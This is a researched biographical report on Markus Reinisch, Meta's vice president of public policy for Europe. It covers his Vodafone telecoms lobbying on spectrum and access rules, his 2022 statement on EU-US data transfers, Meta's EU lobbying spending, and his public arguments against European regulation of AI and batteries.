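# Markus Reinisch: career and role as Meta's vice president of public policy for Europe

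## Education and career in telecoms before Meta

Markus Reinisch is vice president for public policy in Europe at Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. He trained as a lawyer and worked in telecoms from the late 1990s until March 2018, when he moved to Facebook, as Meta was then called.

A company's public policy department represents it to governments and regulators, which includes lobbying, and advises it on coming laws. The head of the department works out which proposals could help or hurt the business, what the company should ask for, and whom to ask. Vodafone, Reinisch's employer before Meta, describes its policy work as engaging and cooperating with governments, regulators and other businesses. In *Publication of the 2016 Annual Report and 2016 Annual General Meeting Notice* (2016), a notice to investors, Vodafone states more directly that it works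 with governments and regulators "to help shape any proposals that impact our business".

At EU level, the European Commission, the EU's executive, makes such proposals. They normally become law only if both the elected European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of the member states' governments, agree. *Digital Networks Act* (2026), the European Parliament's summary of a current telecoms bill, describes the two as deciding "on an equal footing". Four EU laws matter most for his present job. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets competition rules for the largest online platforms. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers how online platforms handle illegal content and related risks. The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages.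 The last three laws came after his years in telecoms, where the arguments were about cables, radio frequencies and the former state telephone monopolies.

### From Vienna to Vodafone

Reinisch has a law degree from the University of Vienna and an LLM, a postgraduate law degree, from the University of Warwick in England. The European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*, which dates from his time at Vodafone, lists both degrees. So do his biography from the 2019 World Government Summit and the most recent one, *Markus Reinisch*, from the mobile industry's trade fair, MWC Barcelona. The two later biographies share most of their wording, so they hardly count as separate evidence. None of the three gives a year for either degree.

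The biographies also name his early employers, again without dates. The dates come only from *Markus Reinisch*, an entry on the organisation-chart site The Org, which cites no source for them. It lists him as a consultant at Deloitte Consulting from 1998 to 2001, a regulatory manager at the telecoms operator Orange from 2001 to 2004, and director of group regulatory development at COLT, another telecoms company, from 2006 to 2007. Neither the entry nor the biographies cover the time between Orange and COLT. The dates fit the European Internet Forum profile, which credits him with more than 15 years in the industry at some point after October 2012. Someone who started in 1998 would have passed 15 years in 2013.

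After COLT he went to Vodafone, the British mobile group. The European Internet Forum mentions senior regulatory roles at Vodafone Germany and at the parent company, and The Org lists a post as head of regulatory affairs, but neither gives dates. The first date a biography gives is October 2012, when he became Group Public Policy Director, a post the World Government Summit calls "Global Public Policy Director". He led the group's dealings with governments and regulators. He was also responsible for managing the business risks that new regulation might bring, which may have influenced what he said in public.

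### The speech of November 2015

The fullest record of his views before he joined Meta is a speech he gave for Vodafone in Brussels on 11 November 2015. Vodafone published the prepared text, so his words on the day may have differed a little. The Commission was preparing to rewrite the EU's telecoms rules and had called a public hearing. Agence Europe (2015) reported that participants argued for changes that would encourage investment, and that many rejected the idea of a European "super-agency" for telecoms.

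In *Remarks by Markus Reinisch, Public Policy Director, Vodafone Group*, Reinisch (2015) began by saying that operators could no longer offer just a single service, such as mobile calls or text messages. They now sold mobile, fixed broadband and television in a bundle, which the industry calls convergence. He argued that regulators were still looking at each of these markets separately, and would therefore miss how a bottleneck (an input that rivals need and one company controls) in one market distorts competition in another.

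His first example was fibre backhaul, the fibre-optic line that connects a mobile mast to the rest of the operator's network. A fast radio link to the phone is of little use if that line is slow. 5G would make mobile networks more dependent on backhaul, since its base stations would be smaller and much closer to the customer. He also wanted regulators to oppose the "remonopolisation" of consumer broadband, by which he meant a return towards dominance by a single fixed-line company. The other bottleneck he listed was exclusive television content, and he thought the worst case was a company that had both the dominant fixed network and the exclusive programmes.

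He spent much of the speech, though, defending the mobile industry's record. He said 4G coverage in Europe had risen from 8% to roughly 76% in four years, faster than in the United States. Vodafone alone was investing €23 billion in its networks through a programme called Project Spring, and coverage in its 12 European markets was 86%.

He also compared mobile and fixed-line speeds, crediting the figures to Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Mobile download speeds had grown tenfold in five years, and 4G now averaged about 15 megabits per second (Mbps). Speeds on VDSL, which is broadband over copper telephone lines, had only tripled, to 20 Mbps. If the multiples apply to those two speeds, mobile started at about 1.5 Mbps and VDSL at just under 7, so both gained a little over 13 Mbps and VDSL was still faster. The upload figures support his case better. Mobile uploads had risen 18-fold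 to 12 Mbps, while VDSL uploads had not even doubled in four years and stood at 3 Mbps. Both comparisons leave out cable and fibre to the home, which are faster kinds of fixed line.

He then said that the mobile sector was not "threatening capital strikes" and that "there is no deregulatory condition attached to our investment", which seems at odds with his later criticism of European regulation at Meta. He was presumably criticising the incumbents, the former state monopolies that still owned most fixed lines, some of which wanted lighter regulation in return for building fibre. But Vodafone gave up very little by making this promise. The rules he was content to keep made incumbents open their networks to competitors, including Vodafone. He wanted considerable changes to the rules that bound Vodafone itself, and said that investment would follow from those changes.

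Those rules concerned spectrum, the radio frequencies that mobile networks use. Two operators cannot transmit on the same frequencies in the same place without interfering with each other, so governments license them, usually by auction and for a set number of years. Reinisch wanted more spectrum soon, and he welcomed the Commission's efforts to speed up the release of the 700 and 800 MHz bands. Harmonisation was more important to him, because each of the then 28 member states ran its own process at its own pace. The price Vodafone paid per head of population differed by up to ten times between Romania and the Netherlands, though he did not say which was more expensive. The per-head figure does not adjust for income, so some of that gap would probably remain under any common system.

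Reinisch wanted countries to harmonise when they released spectrum. The first European auction of 4G spectrum had taken place in 2010, but five years later none was available in Malta. He also objected to auctions with high reserve prices (the minimum bid) or rules that favoured new entrants, and asked for a narrow, common list of the cases in which regulators may intervene in this way. He wanted simpler renewal and longer licences, ideally "perpetual" ones, so that operators could treat spectrum as "a true asset".

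The EU had already tried some of this. In September 2013 the Commission proposed the Connected Continent regulation, which would have coordinated spectrum licensing, among other things (Mann, 2014, *European Parliament passes telecoms reform package*). Reinisch called it a missed opportunity. The commissioner Andrus Ansip largely agreed. Agence Europe's *Council not brave enough on Connected Continent, Ansip regrets* reports that he wanted EU countries to work together far more on allocating frequencies. The obstacle, then, was national governments, which run the spectrum auctions and collect the money.

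### How the requests fitted Vodafone's position

In 2015, Vodafone had a very large mobile business but a small fixed-line one. Its *Taxation and our total economic contribution to public finances 2015-16* reports 462 million mobile customers and 13.4 million fixed broadband customers. To correct this imbalance, the company had bought the cable operators Kabel Deutschland in Germany in 2013 and ONO in Spain in 2014 (Whalley and Curwen, 2018, *Vodafone signals the demise of copper*). Its talks with the cable group Liberty Global about exchanging assets failed in late September 2015, some six weeks before the speech. Fixed broadband was still growing, and Vodafone (2016) reported a record 1.3 million new customers for the year to March 2016. But where Vodafone had no lines of its own, it had to rent them, often from a competitor.

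The dispute was sharpest in Britain, where the incumbent is BT and its network division is Openreach. Three weeks before the Brussels hearing, the *Vodafone submission to Ofcom's Digital Communications Review* (2015) called for the structural separation of Openreach from BT. In the first six months of 2015, Openreach had been late with nearly half of Vodafone's orders for the high-bandwidth fibre that Vodafone's mobile network depended on. The submission also asked for fair access to exclusive premium television, arguing that customers would increasingly choose a bundle for its programmes.

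Eight days after the hearing, Vodafone took the same complaint to the Competition and Markets Authority, which was examining BT's plan to buy the mobile operator EE. The authority had provisionally found no substantial harm to competition, in part because BT already had a legal duty not to discriminate between customers and there was little evidence that it had done so. Vodafone (2015) replied that such discrimination is hard to detect, so a lack of evidence proves little, and that owning EE would give BT a stronger motive to raise the price or lower the quality of backhaul for its rivals. The bottlenecks Reinisch discussed in his speech were ones Vodafone was fighting over that same month. Neither British document names him, so they show the company's position but not his part in it.

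Vodafone raised similar concerns in its June 2016 statement of risks to investors. It warned of "potential re monopolisation by incumbent operators", close to the word Reinisch had used, and of failing to get infrastructure or content at a reasonable price. It also warned that governments could charge "unreasonably high prices to obtain or renew spectrum". The group spent £7.7 billion on spectrum between 2013 and 2016. A company with licences on that scale gains a great deal if it never has to bid for them again, and it also benefits if auctions stop favouring newcomers.

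Reinisch wanted regulators to hold back the established companies in fixed lines, where Vodafone was the challenger, but to stop helping challengers in mobile, where Vodafone was one of the established companies. His partial answer to this tension was that mobile was already competitive. Most countries had three or four mobile networks, plus an active market of firms that sold service over networks they did not own. Fixed lines are harder to duplicate, so there is some reason to treat the two differently. Still, a perpetual licence would protect the existing mobile networks from a potential new competitor.

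### What the 2018 Code did

The Commission published its proposal in September 2016. Vodafone (2016) praised it for resisting calls to deregulate the incumbents' networks and for strengthening access to ducts and poles, which lets rivals install fibre. Vodafone wanted tougher rules on separating incumbents' network businesses from their retail arms. It also said the proposal stopped short of full spectrum harmonisation and "indefinite spectrum licences". The request for perpetual licences was therefore still company policy ten months after the speech.

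The final law, the European Union's *European Electronic Communications Code* (2018), dates from 11 December of that year, nine months after Reinisch had left for Facebook. Under Article 49, time-limited licences for wireless broadband in harmonised bands must be valid for at least 15 years, and member states must give holders at least 20 years of regulatory predictability, extending the licence if necessary. At least two years before a licence expires, the regulator must assess whether an extension would serve efficient use of the spectrum, certain public interests and competition. It must then grant the extension unless those criteria weigh against doing so or the regulator has already begun enforcement action against the holder. This procedure is fairly generous to holders and close to the streamlined renewal Reinisch had asked for, but it does not make licences perpetual.

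He also got some of what he wanted on timing. The European Parliament's *European Electronic Communications Code* (2018), a summary of the law, says 5G frequencies had to be available across the Union by the end of 2020. He got much less on price. Article 42 of the European Union's Code lets member states decide whether their authorities may charge fees for spectrum. The fees must ensure the best use of the frequencies, but the article sets no common price, so a gap like the one between Romania and the Netherlands could continue.

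For fixed networks, the Code updated the rules on access and added provisions on co-investment, where operators share the cost of building new lines. It also gave customers who buy bundles better protection. The European Parliament's summary includes nothing on exclusive content. According to the summary, the law now also covered messaging apps, so rules he had lobbied on for his previous employer extended to products such as WhatsApp, which his new employer owned. No evidence links any of these provisions to his speech in particular, and he was one of many people the Commission heard.

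The idea of perpetual licences returned in January 2026, when the Commission proposed the Digital Networks Act, which would let operators hold spectrum for an unlimited time, according to Reuters' *European telcos to get unlimited radio spectrum under EU draft law* (2026). (Reuters gives the present minimum licence as 20 years, which combines the two periods in Article 49.) The European Commission (2026) says the act will ultimately replace the 2018 Code, but the Parliament and the Council have to agree first. In June, Newman (2026) reported in *EU plan for unlimited spectrum licenses questioned by key lawmaker* that a leading European lawmaker had warned that unlimited licences could entrench incumbent operators and harm smaller companies. Reinisch had described much the same danger in 2015, but in fixed lines.

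## His post at Meta and what it covers

Reinisch joined Facebook in March 2018 as vice president for public policy in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The month comes from biographies published by the World Government Summit and the American Council on Germany. They match almost word for word, so both are probably based on a text that Facebook supplied.

His region later narrowed to Europe alone, and he signed a company post in February 2022 as vice president for Europe. The change probably came around the start of that year, since The Org lists the wider post as ending in 2022 and a new role at Meta as starting that January. The heading of his profile for the 2022 Copenhagen Democracy Summit still included the Middle East and Africa in his region. The biography below it said he joined in 2018 as vice president for Europe, which is wrong if the 2019 version is right.

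According to the Copenhagen biography, he had also overseen Meta's economic policy strategy since 2022. The conference 5G Italy gave his title as "Vice President, Public Policy Europe and Global Economic Policy". He seems to have given up two regions and taken on economic policy for the whole company, though no source explains what that work covers or why the job changed.

He may no longer have that second responsibility. An undated biography from MWC Barcelona leaves it out, and the byline of *Can Europe Seize the AI Moment?* (Reinisch, 2026), a post from April 2026, gives his title only as "VP of Public Policy, Europe". Somebody else may now run economic policy, or he may have been using a shorter title. The post, which reproduces remarks he made in Brussels on 24 March, is also the latest dated evidence that he works at Meta. Nothing later confirms that he was still in the job in December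 2026.

### What the job consists of

He manages the company's "regional public policy strategy" and its "key relationships with senior policy stakeholders", according to the biographies. This one-sentence description of the job has barely changed since 2019.

Reinisch's biographies do not list privacy, competition, content or AI, the subjects of most of the EU rules that bind Meta. Richard Allan held the same regional title before him, and his profile from the American technology think tank ITIF, *Richard Allan*, lists privacy, online child safety, freedom of expression and e-commerce regulation among his issues. The difference may be one of style, since whoever runs European policy for Meta can hardly avoid privacy.

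Allan also described the department in Facebook's *Overview of Policy Team in EMEA*, a recruitment page from around 2017. He wrote that policymakers mostly needed information, and that his team translated between the languages of technology and government. The team sat with the communications staff and worked closely with the lawyers, the product developers and the people who review reported posts. Allan was then spending much of his time on hate speech, talking to the European Commission, several national governments, campaign groups and legal experts. Directors under him covered groups of countries, one of which consisted of Germany, Austria, Switzerland, France, Spain and Portugal.

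Reinisch presumably took over much of this structure, although Meta may have reorganised it since. Allan was writing to attract applicants and did not mention lobbying.

### His place in the company

Reinisch probably succeeded Allan directly, but no source states this. Allan had led the regional policy work since June 2009. By 27 November 2018, when he gave evidence to a committee of British MPs and members of eight other parliaments, his title was "Vice President of Policy Solutions" (transcript in House of Commons, *Disinformation and fake news*, 2018). He left at the end of 2019, according to Reuters Institute's *Richard Allan*. These dates fit a handover in March 2018, although Allan still represented Facebook at the November hearing, eight months after Reinisch had arrived.

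Other executives led global policy. In October 2018, BNN Bloomberg (2018) reported that Facebook had hired Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, and described Joel Kaplan as its head of global policy. The Irish Examiner's *Meta 'won't shy' from calling Trump if EU digital rules target company* reports that Clegg went on to lead global affairs until January 2025, when Kaplan replaced him. Kaplan had joined in 2011 after serving as a White House deputy chief of staff under George W. Bush (Meta's *Joel Kaplan*). Kaplan's remit includes Reinisch's, but no public source states whether Reinisch reports to him directly. The Org shows Reinisch with no direct reports, which is surely a gap in its data.

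Two other posts are easy to confuse with his. Angelika Gifford became Meta's vice president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, a title similar to his original one, but her job was to lead Meta's business in the region and work with its clients. Aura Salla became public policy director and head of EU affairs in Brussels in May 2020 and led the team that deals with the EU institutions, according to Digital Watch's *Facebook's new head of EU Affairs comes from the EPSC*. She probably worked under Reinisch, though Digital Watch does not mention him.

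People other than Reinisch seem to have done Meta's day-to-day lobbying in Brussels. LobbyFacts' *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, which republishes entries from the EU's lobbying register, does not list him among the people who held a European Parliament access pass for the company between 2012 and May 2024. Nobody needs such a pass to meet a commissioner, so his absence from the list does not show that he stayed away from EU politicians.

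Building relationships with senior policymakers takes a lot of arranging, and attempts can fail. In December 2024 Meta's lobbyists emailed Michael McGrath, the new EU commissioner for justice, to propose a meeting with Clegg about how the enforcement of data protection rules affected innovation. They wrote again on 7 January, offered Kaplan as well a week later, and asked one last time the week after that. The Irish Times' *Ireland's EU commissioner snubs offer to meet top Meta executive* (2025) found no written reply in the released correspondence, and McGrath's spokeswoman blamed scheduling. The head of McGrath's office did meet senior Meta lobbyists in late January.

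Meta had more success in April 2026, when it asked to meet the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions and advises on new laws. The EDPS's *Minutes of the meeting with Meta on 20 April 2026* (2026) record that the company presented its AI products and welcomed the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's proposal to simplify its digital rules. Meta also objected to draft guidance on how the DSA and the GDPR interact. Platforms remove many posts automatically, and Meta argued that the regulators' reading of Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions made purely by automated means, would make its services less safe. The minutes do not name anyone from Meta.

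### The 2022 dispute over data transfers

Reinisch was Meta's named spokesman in a dispute over whether the company had threatened to leave Europe. The dispute began with a legal problem that Meta could not solve by itself.

EU law lets companies send personal data abroad only if the data stays properly protected. The simplest route is for the Commission to decide that the other country's protection is adequate. The Commission made two such decisions for American companies that signed up to a set of privacy principles, but the European Court of Justice struck down both, Safe Harbour in 2015 and Privacy Shield in July 2020.

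The court objected to American surveillance law. Meyer (2022), in *Meta's European warning wasn't a threat*, explains that US intelligence agencies can collect foreigners' data from American technology companies, which cannot refuse, and that Europeans have no meaningful way to stop it. EU law treats privacy as a fundamental right and requires strict controls and a route for complaints. A company cannot promise on its government's behalf that Europeans' privacy will be respected.

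After 2020 Meta relied on standard contractual clauses, a contract template that the European Commission has approved for sending data abroad. By February 2022 the Irish Data Protection Commission, Meta's main privacy regulator in the EU, had provisionally concluded that these clauses were also inadequate. In its annual report that month, Meta warned investors that without the clauses or some alternative it would "likely be unable to offer" some of its most important services in Europe, including Facebook and Instagram. Many news outlets reported this as a threat.

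Reinisch replied within days in a post titled *Meta Is Absolutely Not Threatening to Leave Europe*. He wrote that the law requires listed companies to tell investors about material risks, and that Meta had mentioned data transfers in its earnings reports since at least the second quarter of 2018. It had raised the specific risk to its European services in each of the previous four quarters. At least 70 other companies, ten of them European, had also reported risks from data transfers. "We have absolutely no desire to withdraw from Europe," he wrote, "of course we don't." He also asked for a replacement for Privacy Shield.

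In February 2022, he dated the Privacy Shield ruling to "last summer", but the ruling came in 2020. The sentence may have come from an earlier company text.

Thubron, in *Meta says it is not threatening to pull Facebook and Instagram*, was not convinced by the denial. He saw "little ambiguity" in the annual report, but thought any threat was empty because Meta would lose so much by leaving. He also noted that Reinisch had not promised to keep the services running whatever happened, or explained what Meta would do if no solution was found.

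Meyer took Meta's side. One analyst had suggested on television that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, might switch the services off for a week to make a point. Meyer thought this would achieve nothing, because nobody was rewriting the GDPR at the time, the Commission could not overrule the court, and the regulators would not respond well to threats. He wrote that if Meta wanted to lobby anyone, it should lobby Washington.

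Reinisch was probably right on the narrow question, since a company that expects to lose the legal basis for its service has to tell its shareholders, and Meta had been doing so for a year. His comparison with 70 other companies is weaker, because he did not claim that any of them had warned of withdrawing its main products from Europe, which was the part of Meta's report that made the news. A warning to investors can also put pressure on politicians, even if the company doesn't intend it to. Reinisch described the cause neutrally, as "a conflict between EU and US laws", and did not ask the United States to change its surveillance rules.

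Like Washington, Meta lobbied against an EU ban on data transfers. It asked Leo Varadkar, Micheál Martin and Simon Coveney, three of Ireland's most senior ministers, to help prevent one, according to the Business Post's *Meta lobbies Taoiseach and Tánaiste over EU ban on data transfers*. Judging by the offices they held, this seems to have been in 2023, when a ban was close.

In May 2023 the Irish regulator ordered Meta to stop sending Facebook users' data to the United States within about five months and fined it €1.2 billion, a record under the GDPR. In July 2023, before the deadline, the Commission approved a third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, after President Biden had put new limits on American surveillance and created a body to hear Europeans' complaints. The framework gave Meta a new legal basis for the transfers, and it never had to carry out its warning. In September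 2025 the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament. He appealed to the Court of Justice, which had struck down both earlier arrangements, and the appeal was pending in late 2025.

### Competition and content cases

Several larger disputes fall within his region, but the accounts of them do not name him. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the DMA. *Enforcement spotlight* (2025), from the European think tank CFG, reports it alongside Apple's €500 million fine. Meta had made users in the EU choose between accepting personalised advertising and paying for a version without advertisements. The Commission decided that the law also required a free version that used less of their personal data. The DMA allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, and Meta's fine was well under 1% of its turnover.

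The ruling on the advertising model mattered more to Meta than the money. The Irish Times' *Facebook owner asked Government to intervene on EU tech regulations* (2025) reports that a Meta lobbyist named Ó Broin wrote to the Irish government on 7 May that the company was "urging member states to intervene". The date suggests that he was writing about the DMA decision. Meta told Mr Burke, the minister it was lobbying, that businesses, charities and even political parties would have to spend much more on advertisements for the same effect. Meta's public response to the decision appears among the featured publications on Kaplan's company profile, so Kaplan, the global head, seems to have taken over the role of spokesman that Reinisch had in 2022.

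The next case concerned the DSA's requirement that platforms give users an easy way to report illegal content and to appeal when the platform removes or demotes a post. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta had made this too hard. On 30 November 2026 it accepted Meta's promises to change, made them legally binding, and gave Meta four months to carry them out (European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

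The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks, down from between 11 and 20. They will pick a common category such as fraud instead of having to write a legal explanation. Meta will also remove messages suggesting that users consult a lawyer first, which the Commission called "emotionally manipulative". People who appeal against a decision will get a text box and can attach up to three files. Meta avoided a fine by agreeing to these changes, according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026).

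Three days later the EU accused Meta of doing too little about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (Digital Journal's *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads* (2026)). Meta had already discussed its anti-fraud work with the Commission's top official for financial services in April 2024, according to LobbyFacts.

### What Meta spends on lobbying the EU

Companies that lobby the EU declare their spending in its Transparency Register. As of 11 May 2026, Meta's entry listed €10 million or more a year, the most of any company, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). That is more than double the €4.25 million it declared in 2020, and the true figure could be much higher because "or more" sets no upper limit.

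In its entry for 2023, Meta declared between €9 million and €10 million in lobbying costs and 41 lobbyists, many of them part-time, equivalent to about 18 full-time staff. It left out employees who spent 5% or less of their time on lobbying. It also paid more than a dozen outside firms, the largest of which received between €400,000 and €500,000. It listed many laws it wanted to discuss, including the AI Act, the DMA, the DSA, the GDPR and several telecoms files of the kind Reinisch had handled at Vodafone.

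LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns for tighter lobbying rules, argues that this money is getting results. It worked with Corporate Europe Observatory, a similar group in Brussels, to compare the Digital Omnibus with the requests of large technology companies and their trade associations, and found that the two matched closely. LobbyControl also counted who attended five Commission workshops held while officials were drafting the package. Of the 138 participants, 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations.

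The attendance figures are good evidence of unequal access, but the matching requests are weaker evidence of influence because others wanted some of the same changes. LobbyControl notes that Mario Draghi, who advised the Commission on competitiveness, had singled out the data protection rules and the AI Act in September 2024.

Kroet (2025) asked Meta for comment when she covered the two groups' earlier spending figures in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, but printed no answer. The Business and Human Rights Centre later invited the company to respond to the comparison with the Omnibus, and its page is titled *Meta did not respond*. However, in a paper for Ireland's presidency of the EU Council, which LobbyControl quotes, Meta complained that the Omnibus "falls significantly short".

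## His public case on European regulation and AI

At Meta, Reinisch has argued that regulation is holding Europe's economy back, especially in AI. The record of his views comes mainly from a debate in May 2025 and a short speech in March 2026. Meta paid for the published account of the debate and published the speech itself, so both present his case as the company wanted.

### The debate of May 2025

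On 12 May 2025 Euronews published *Europe's digital dilemma*, an account of the broadcaster's online debate about relations between Europe and the United States. The article is labelled "partner content", which means that Meta paid for it and controlled the final text. It is unclear whether Meta also paid for the debate. The other speakers came from the drug company GSK, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Polish government. The article opens with the Commission's enforcement of the DMA, under which Meta had been fined the month before, but it quotes nobody from the Commission or from a consumer group.

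Reinisch said that Europe was slowly giving up its "excessive caution", but not fast enough, and that it was falling behind in growth, productivity and investment, particularly in AI and technology. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness offers good support for this. According to Truth on the Market's *Draghi Report Highlights Why to Be Wary of the ‘Brussels Effect’* (2024), the gap in productivity growth between the EU and the United States shrinks to 0.2 percentage points without the technology sector. Draghi blamed regulation for part of the problem. He also wanted Europe to invest an extra €750 billion to €800 billion a year, and Reinisch has said much less about where that money would come from.

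He then said that Europe had around 270 regulators, each with its own interpretation and agenda, and that there was "no standardisation, no harmonisation". The number comes from the Draghi report, which took it from a research firm. Cullen International's *Draghi competitiveness report* (2024) explains that more than 270 agencies oversee digital networks across the member states, or about ten per country.

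This figure counts agencies and does not measure how often two of them interpret the same rule differently. Many presumably do different jobs, such as licensing radio frequencies or handling privacy complaints. Uneven enforcement is still a real problem. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) notes that Draghi gave the GDPR as an example, because member states enforce it differently and some add their own requirements. But it also points out that only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which apply to companies like Meta that build them. The Commission also enforces the DMA, and the Irish regulator takes the lead on Meta's handling of personal data, so Meta deals mainly with two authorities on the laws that matter most to it. The complaint is more convincing for a company that sells high-risk AI systems, because national authorities enforce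 those rules.

Reinisch had made a similar point about spectrum in 2015, when he objected to 28 countries each running its own process. It is probably the most consistent theme in his public statements. The complaint also comes from outside the company. Dariusz Standerski, the Polish secretary of state for digital affairs, said in the same debate that Europe needed "a consistent legal system across the continent".

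He also said that advertisers earn nearly four euros in revenue for each euro they spend on personalised advertisements on Meta's platforms. He was almost certainly using Meta's own research, since *Meta’s Personalized Ads Boost Europe’s Economy* (Matras, 2025) gives the figure as €3.98. Derya Matras, who runs Meta's business with advertisers in the region, argues in the post against the changes that the Commission wanted under the DMA. She writes that Meta developed the method with the University of California, Berkeley, and that the US National Bureau of Economic Research published it. She says Meta then used Eurostat data to estimate that €213 billion of economic activity and 1.44 million jobs were "linked to" its advertising in 2024.

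Even if the €3.98 is correct, it is revenue, not profit. A shop that keeps 25 cents of each euro of sales after paying for its goods would make about one euro from that €3.98, roughly the cost of the advertisement. Some of the extra sales must also come at the expense of other European shops, so a gain for the advertiser need not be a gain for Europe. More importantly for the argument about the DMA, the figure is an average return on Meta's advertising as it is now. The Commission's critics need to know how much lower the return would be on advertisements that use less personal data, which the average doesn't show. Meta depends on advertising revenue, so it has an obvious interest in the answer.

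Reinisch added that regulation that "singles out certain non-European platforms" holds back Europe as well. Most of the companies the DMA covers are American, but the law selects them by size and also covers Booking.com, which is Dutch.

He ended by warning against protectionism and calling on Europe to "fall back in love with the future", a line he used again ten months later. In between, the programme of the Adopt AI conference in Paris listed a 15-minute talk by him on 25 November 2025, *From Regulation to Realization*, on how Europe could "compete and win" in AI. There seems to be no public record of what he said there.

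### The Brussels speech of March 2026

Meta held its Brussels AI Symposium on 24 March 2026, with the eyewear group EssilorLuxottica and eco, a German internet industry association, as supporting partners. Reinisch had five minutes to welcome the guests. Meta's event page, *Brussels AI Symposium* (2026), lists Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, and Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, among the speakers after him. Executives from Meta's wearables business, EssilorLuxottica and Circus Group spoke on a later panel.

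He began with what he called uncomfortable truths. He said frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, was becoming "a two-horse race between the United States and China". In his view, Europe was at best a distant third and could fall behind India or the Middle East, where investment and adoption were moving quickly. He said the race would also decide whether "Western democratic values" shaped the technology.

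Few people would dispute that the United States and China lead in AI, but it is less clear what this means for regulation. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, describes EU digital law as precautionary because it limits companies in advance to prevent harm that might be irreversible, whereas American regulators tend to wait for evidence of harm. Reinisch complains that the precautionary approach causes delays. But a race makes precaution more valuable in one respect, since competitors who are afraid of losing have a reason to skip it. And if European values include privacy, rules such as the GDPR are one way Europe puts its values into technology.

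In his speech, Reinisch presented AI as a matter of growth and geopolitics. He did not mention safety risks from advanced models, such as misuse by criminals or systems that their developers cannot control. The speech was a five-minute welcome, so the omission may be very weak evidence of what he thinks. Still, his public case covers the drawbacks of regulating AI and leaves out the harms the rules are meant to prevent.

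He then considered three answers to Europe's weakness, starting with digital sovereignty. He said he personally saw the case for "certain forms" of it, but that Europe would miss its chance if it waited until it could replicate "every layer of the stack", from chips and data centres to applications. He described Europe's main problem as a "relevance crisis" and said "pulling up the drawbridge" would not make it relevant.

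This is a good argument against total self-sufficiency, but very few supporters of sovereignty want that. They more often want Europe to control the technology it depends on, or at least to have an alternative if a foreign supplier or government cuts it off. In Meta's dispute over data transfers, for example, Europeans could have lost Facebook and Instagram because of a legal conflict that European customers could do nothing about. Like Reinisch in his 2015 speech, supporters of sovereignty also worry about bottlenecks, though their concern is American cloud and AI companies rather than telephone monopolies.

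Europe can both build AI and adopt it. The Commission's AI Continent Plan of April 2025 includes large computing centres in Europe and measures to get more businesses to use AI. At the Euronews debate, Zach Helzer of the US Chamber of Commerce praised the plan's ambitions but doubted that Brussels could carry them out.

Reinisch was "much more sympathetic" to simplification, the EU's effort to cut and merge its rules, but called its execution "underwhelming" and said Europe seemed to be moving backward more than forward. He suggested this was unsurprising because the officials reforming the rules had often just finished writing them.

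He did not say which steps he had in mind, or mention the GDPR, the DMA, the AI Act or the Digital Omnibus in the speech. Other sources give better evidence for his complaint. The European Parliamentary Research Service describes how one company could have to comply with the GDPR, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act (the EU's law on the security of digital products), each with different deadlines, reporting procedures and authorities. In a submission to the EU's Digital Fitness Check, a review of its digital rules, Meta described delayed products, missing features and services that never launched in Europe, citing the experience of Apple, Google and OpenAI as well as its own.

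Campaigners against corporate lobbying had found that the Digital Omnibus closely matched what large technology companies had asked for, which makes the complaint that it was "underwhelming" seem a little hard to justify. His point about the officials is also weaker than it sounds, because people who wrote a law usually know where it conflicts with other laws, and the Parliament and the Council have to approve most changes anyway. "Simplification" can mean removing duplicate reporting without reducing anyone's protection, but it can also mean narrowing the right to privacy.

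Reinisch argued that Europe should build on its strengths, which he listed as science, design, engineering and turning technology into products that people trust. His example was Meta's partnership on smart glasses with EssilorLuxottica, the French-Italian owner of Ray-Ban. He believed wearables would become "the next computing platform".

This is hard to reconcile with the beginning of the speech. If the race at the frontier is what matters, designing very good frames for an American company's AI does not put Europe in it. Reinisch could reply that most of a technology's economic benefit goes to those who use it well. That may be true, but then the two-horse race is much less alarming than he made it sound.

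Reinisch was speaking for Meta, and the speech is best read that way. The word "personally" and his remark about being more sympathetic to simplification suggest some views of his own, but the event page presents his closing lines, that Europe needs "fewer self-inflicted barriers" and more confidence, as the message of the whole evening.

### The battery rule and Meta's glasses

He criticised only one rule in any detail, the requirement that batteries be replaceable. He said such requirements did not fit this new kind of product and hurt the "impeccable Italian design" of the glasses.

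The rule, Article 11 of the EU's 2023 Batteries Regulation, requires companies to design most products with portable batteries so that the user can remove and replace the battery at any time during the product's life. According to the European Commission's *Public consultation on adding exemptions to the rule on portable batteries* (2026), the rule is meant to let people keep products for longer and to make used batteries easier to collect for recycling. The regulation already allowed batteries that only independent professionals can replace in some products, such as certain appliances for wet conditions and some medical devices.

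According to European Commission guidelines, Article 11 applies only from 18 February 2027, almost eleven months after Reinisch spoke. Meta was already selling AI glasses without a display in 11 EU countries, including Italy, France and Germany, according to its web page *AI glasses supported countries*. The model missing from Europe was the newer Meta Ray-Ban Display, which has a small screen in the lens and was then on sale only in the United States.

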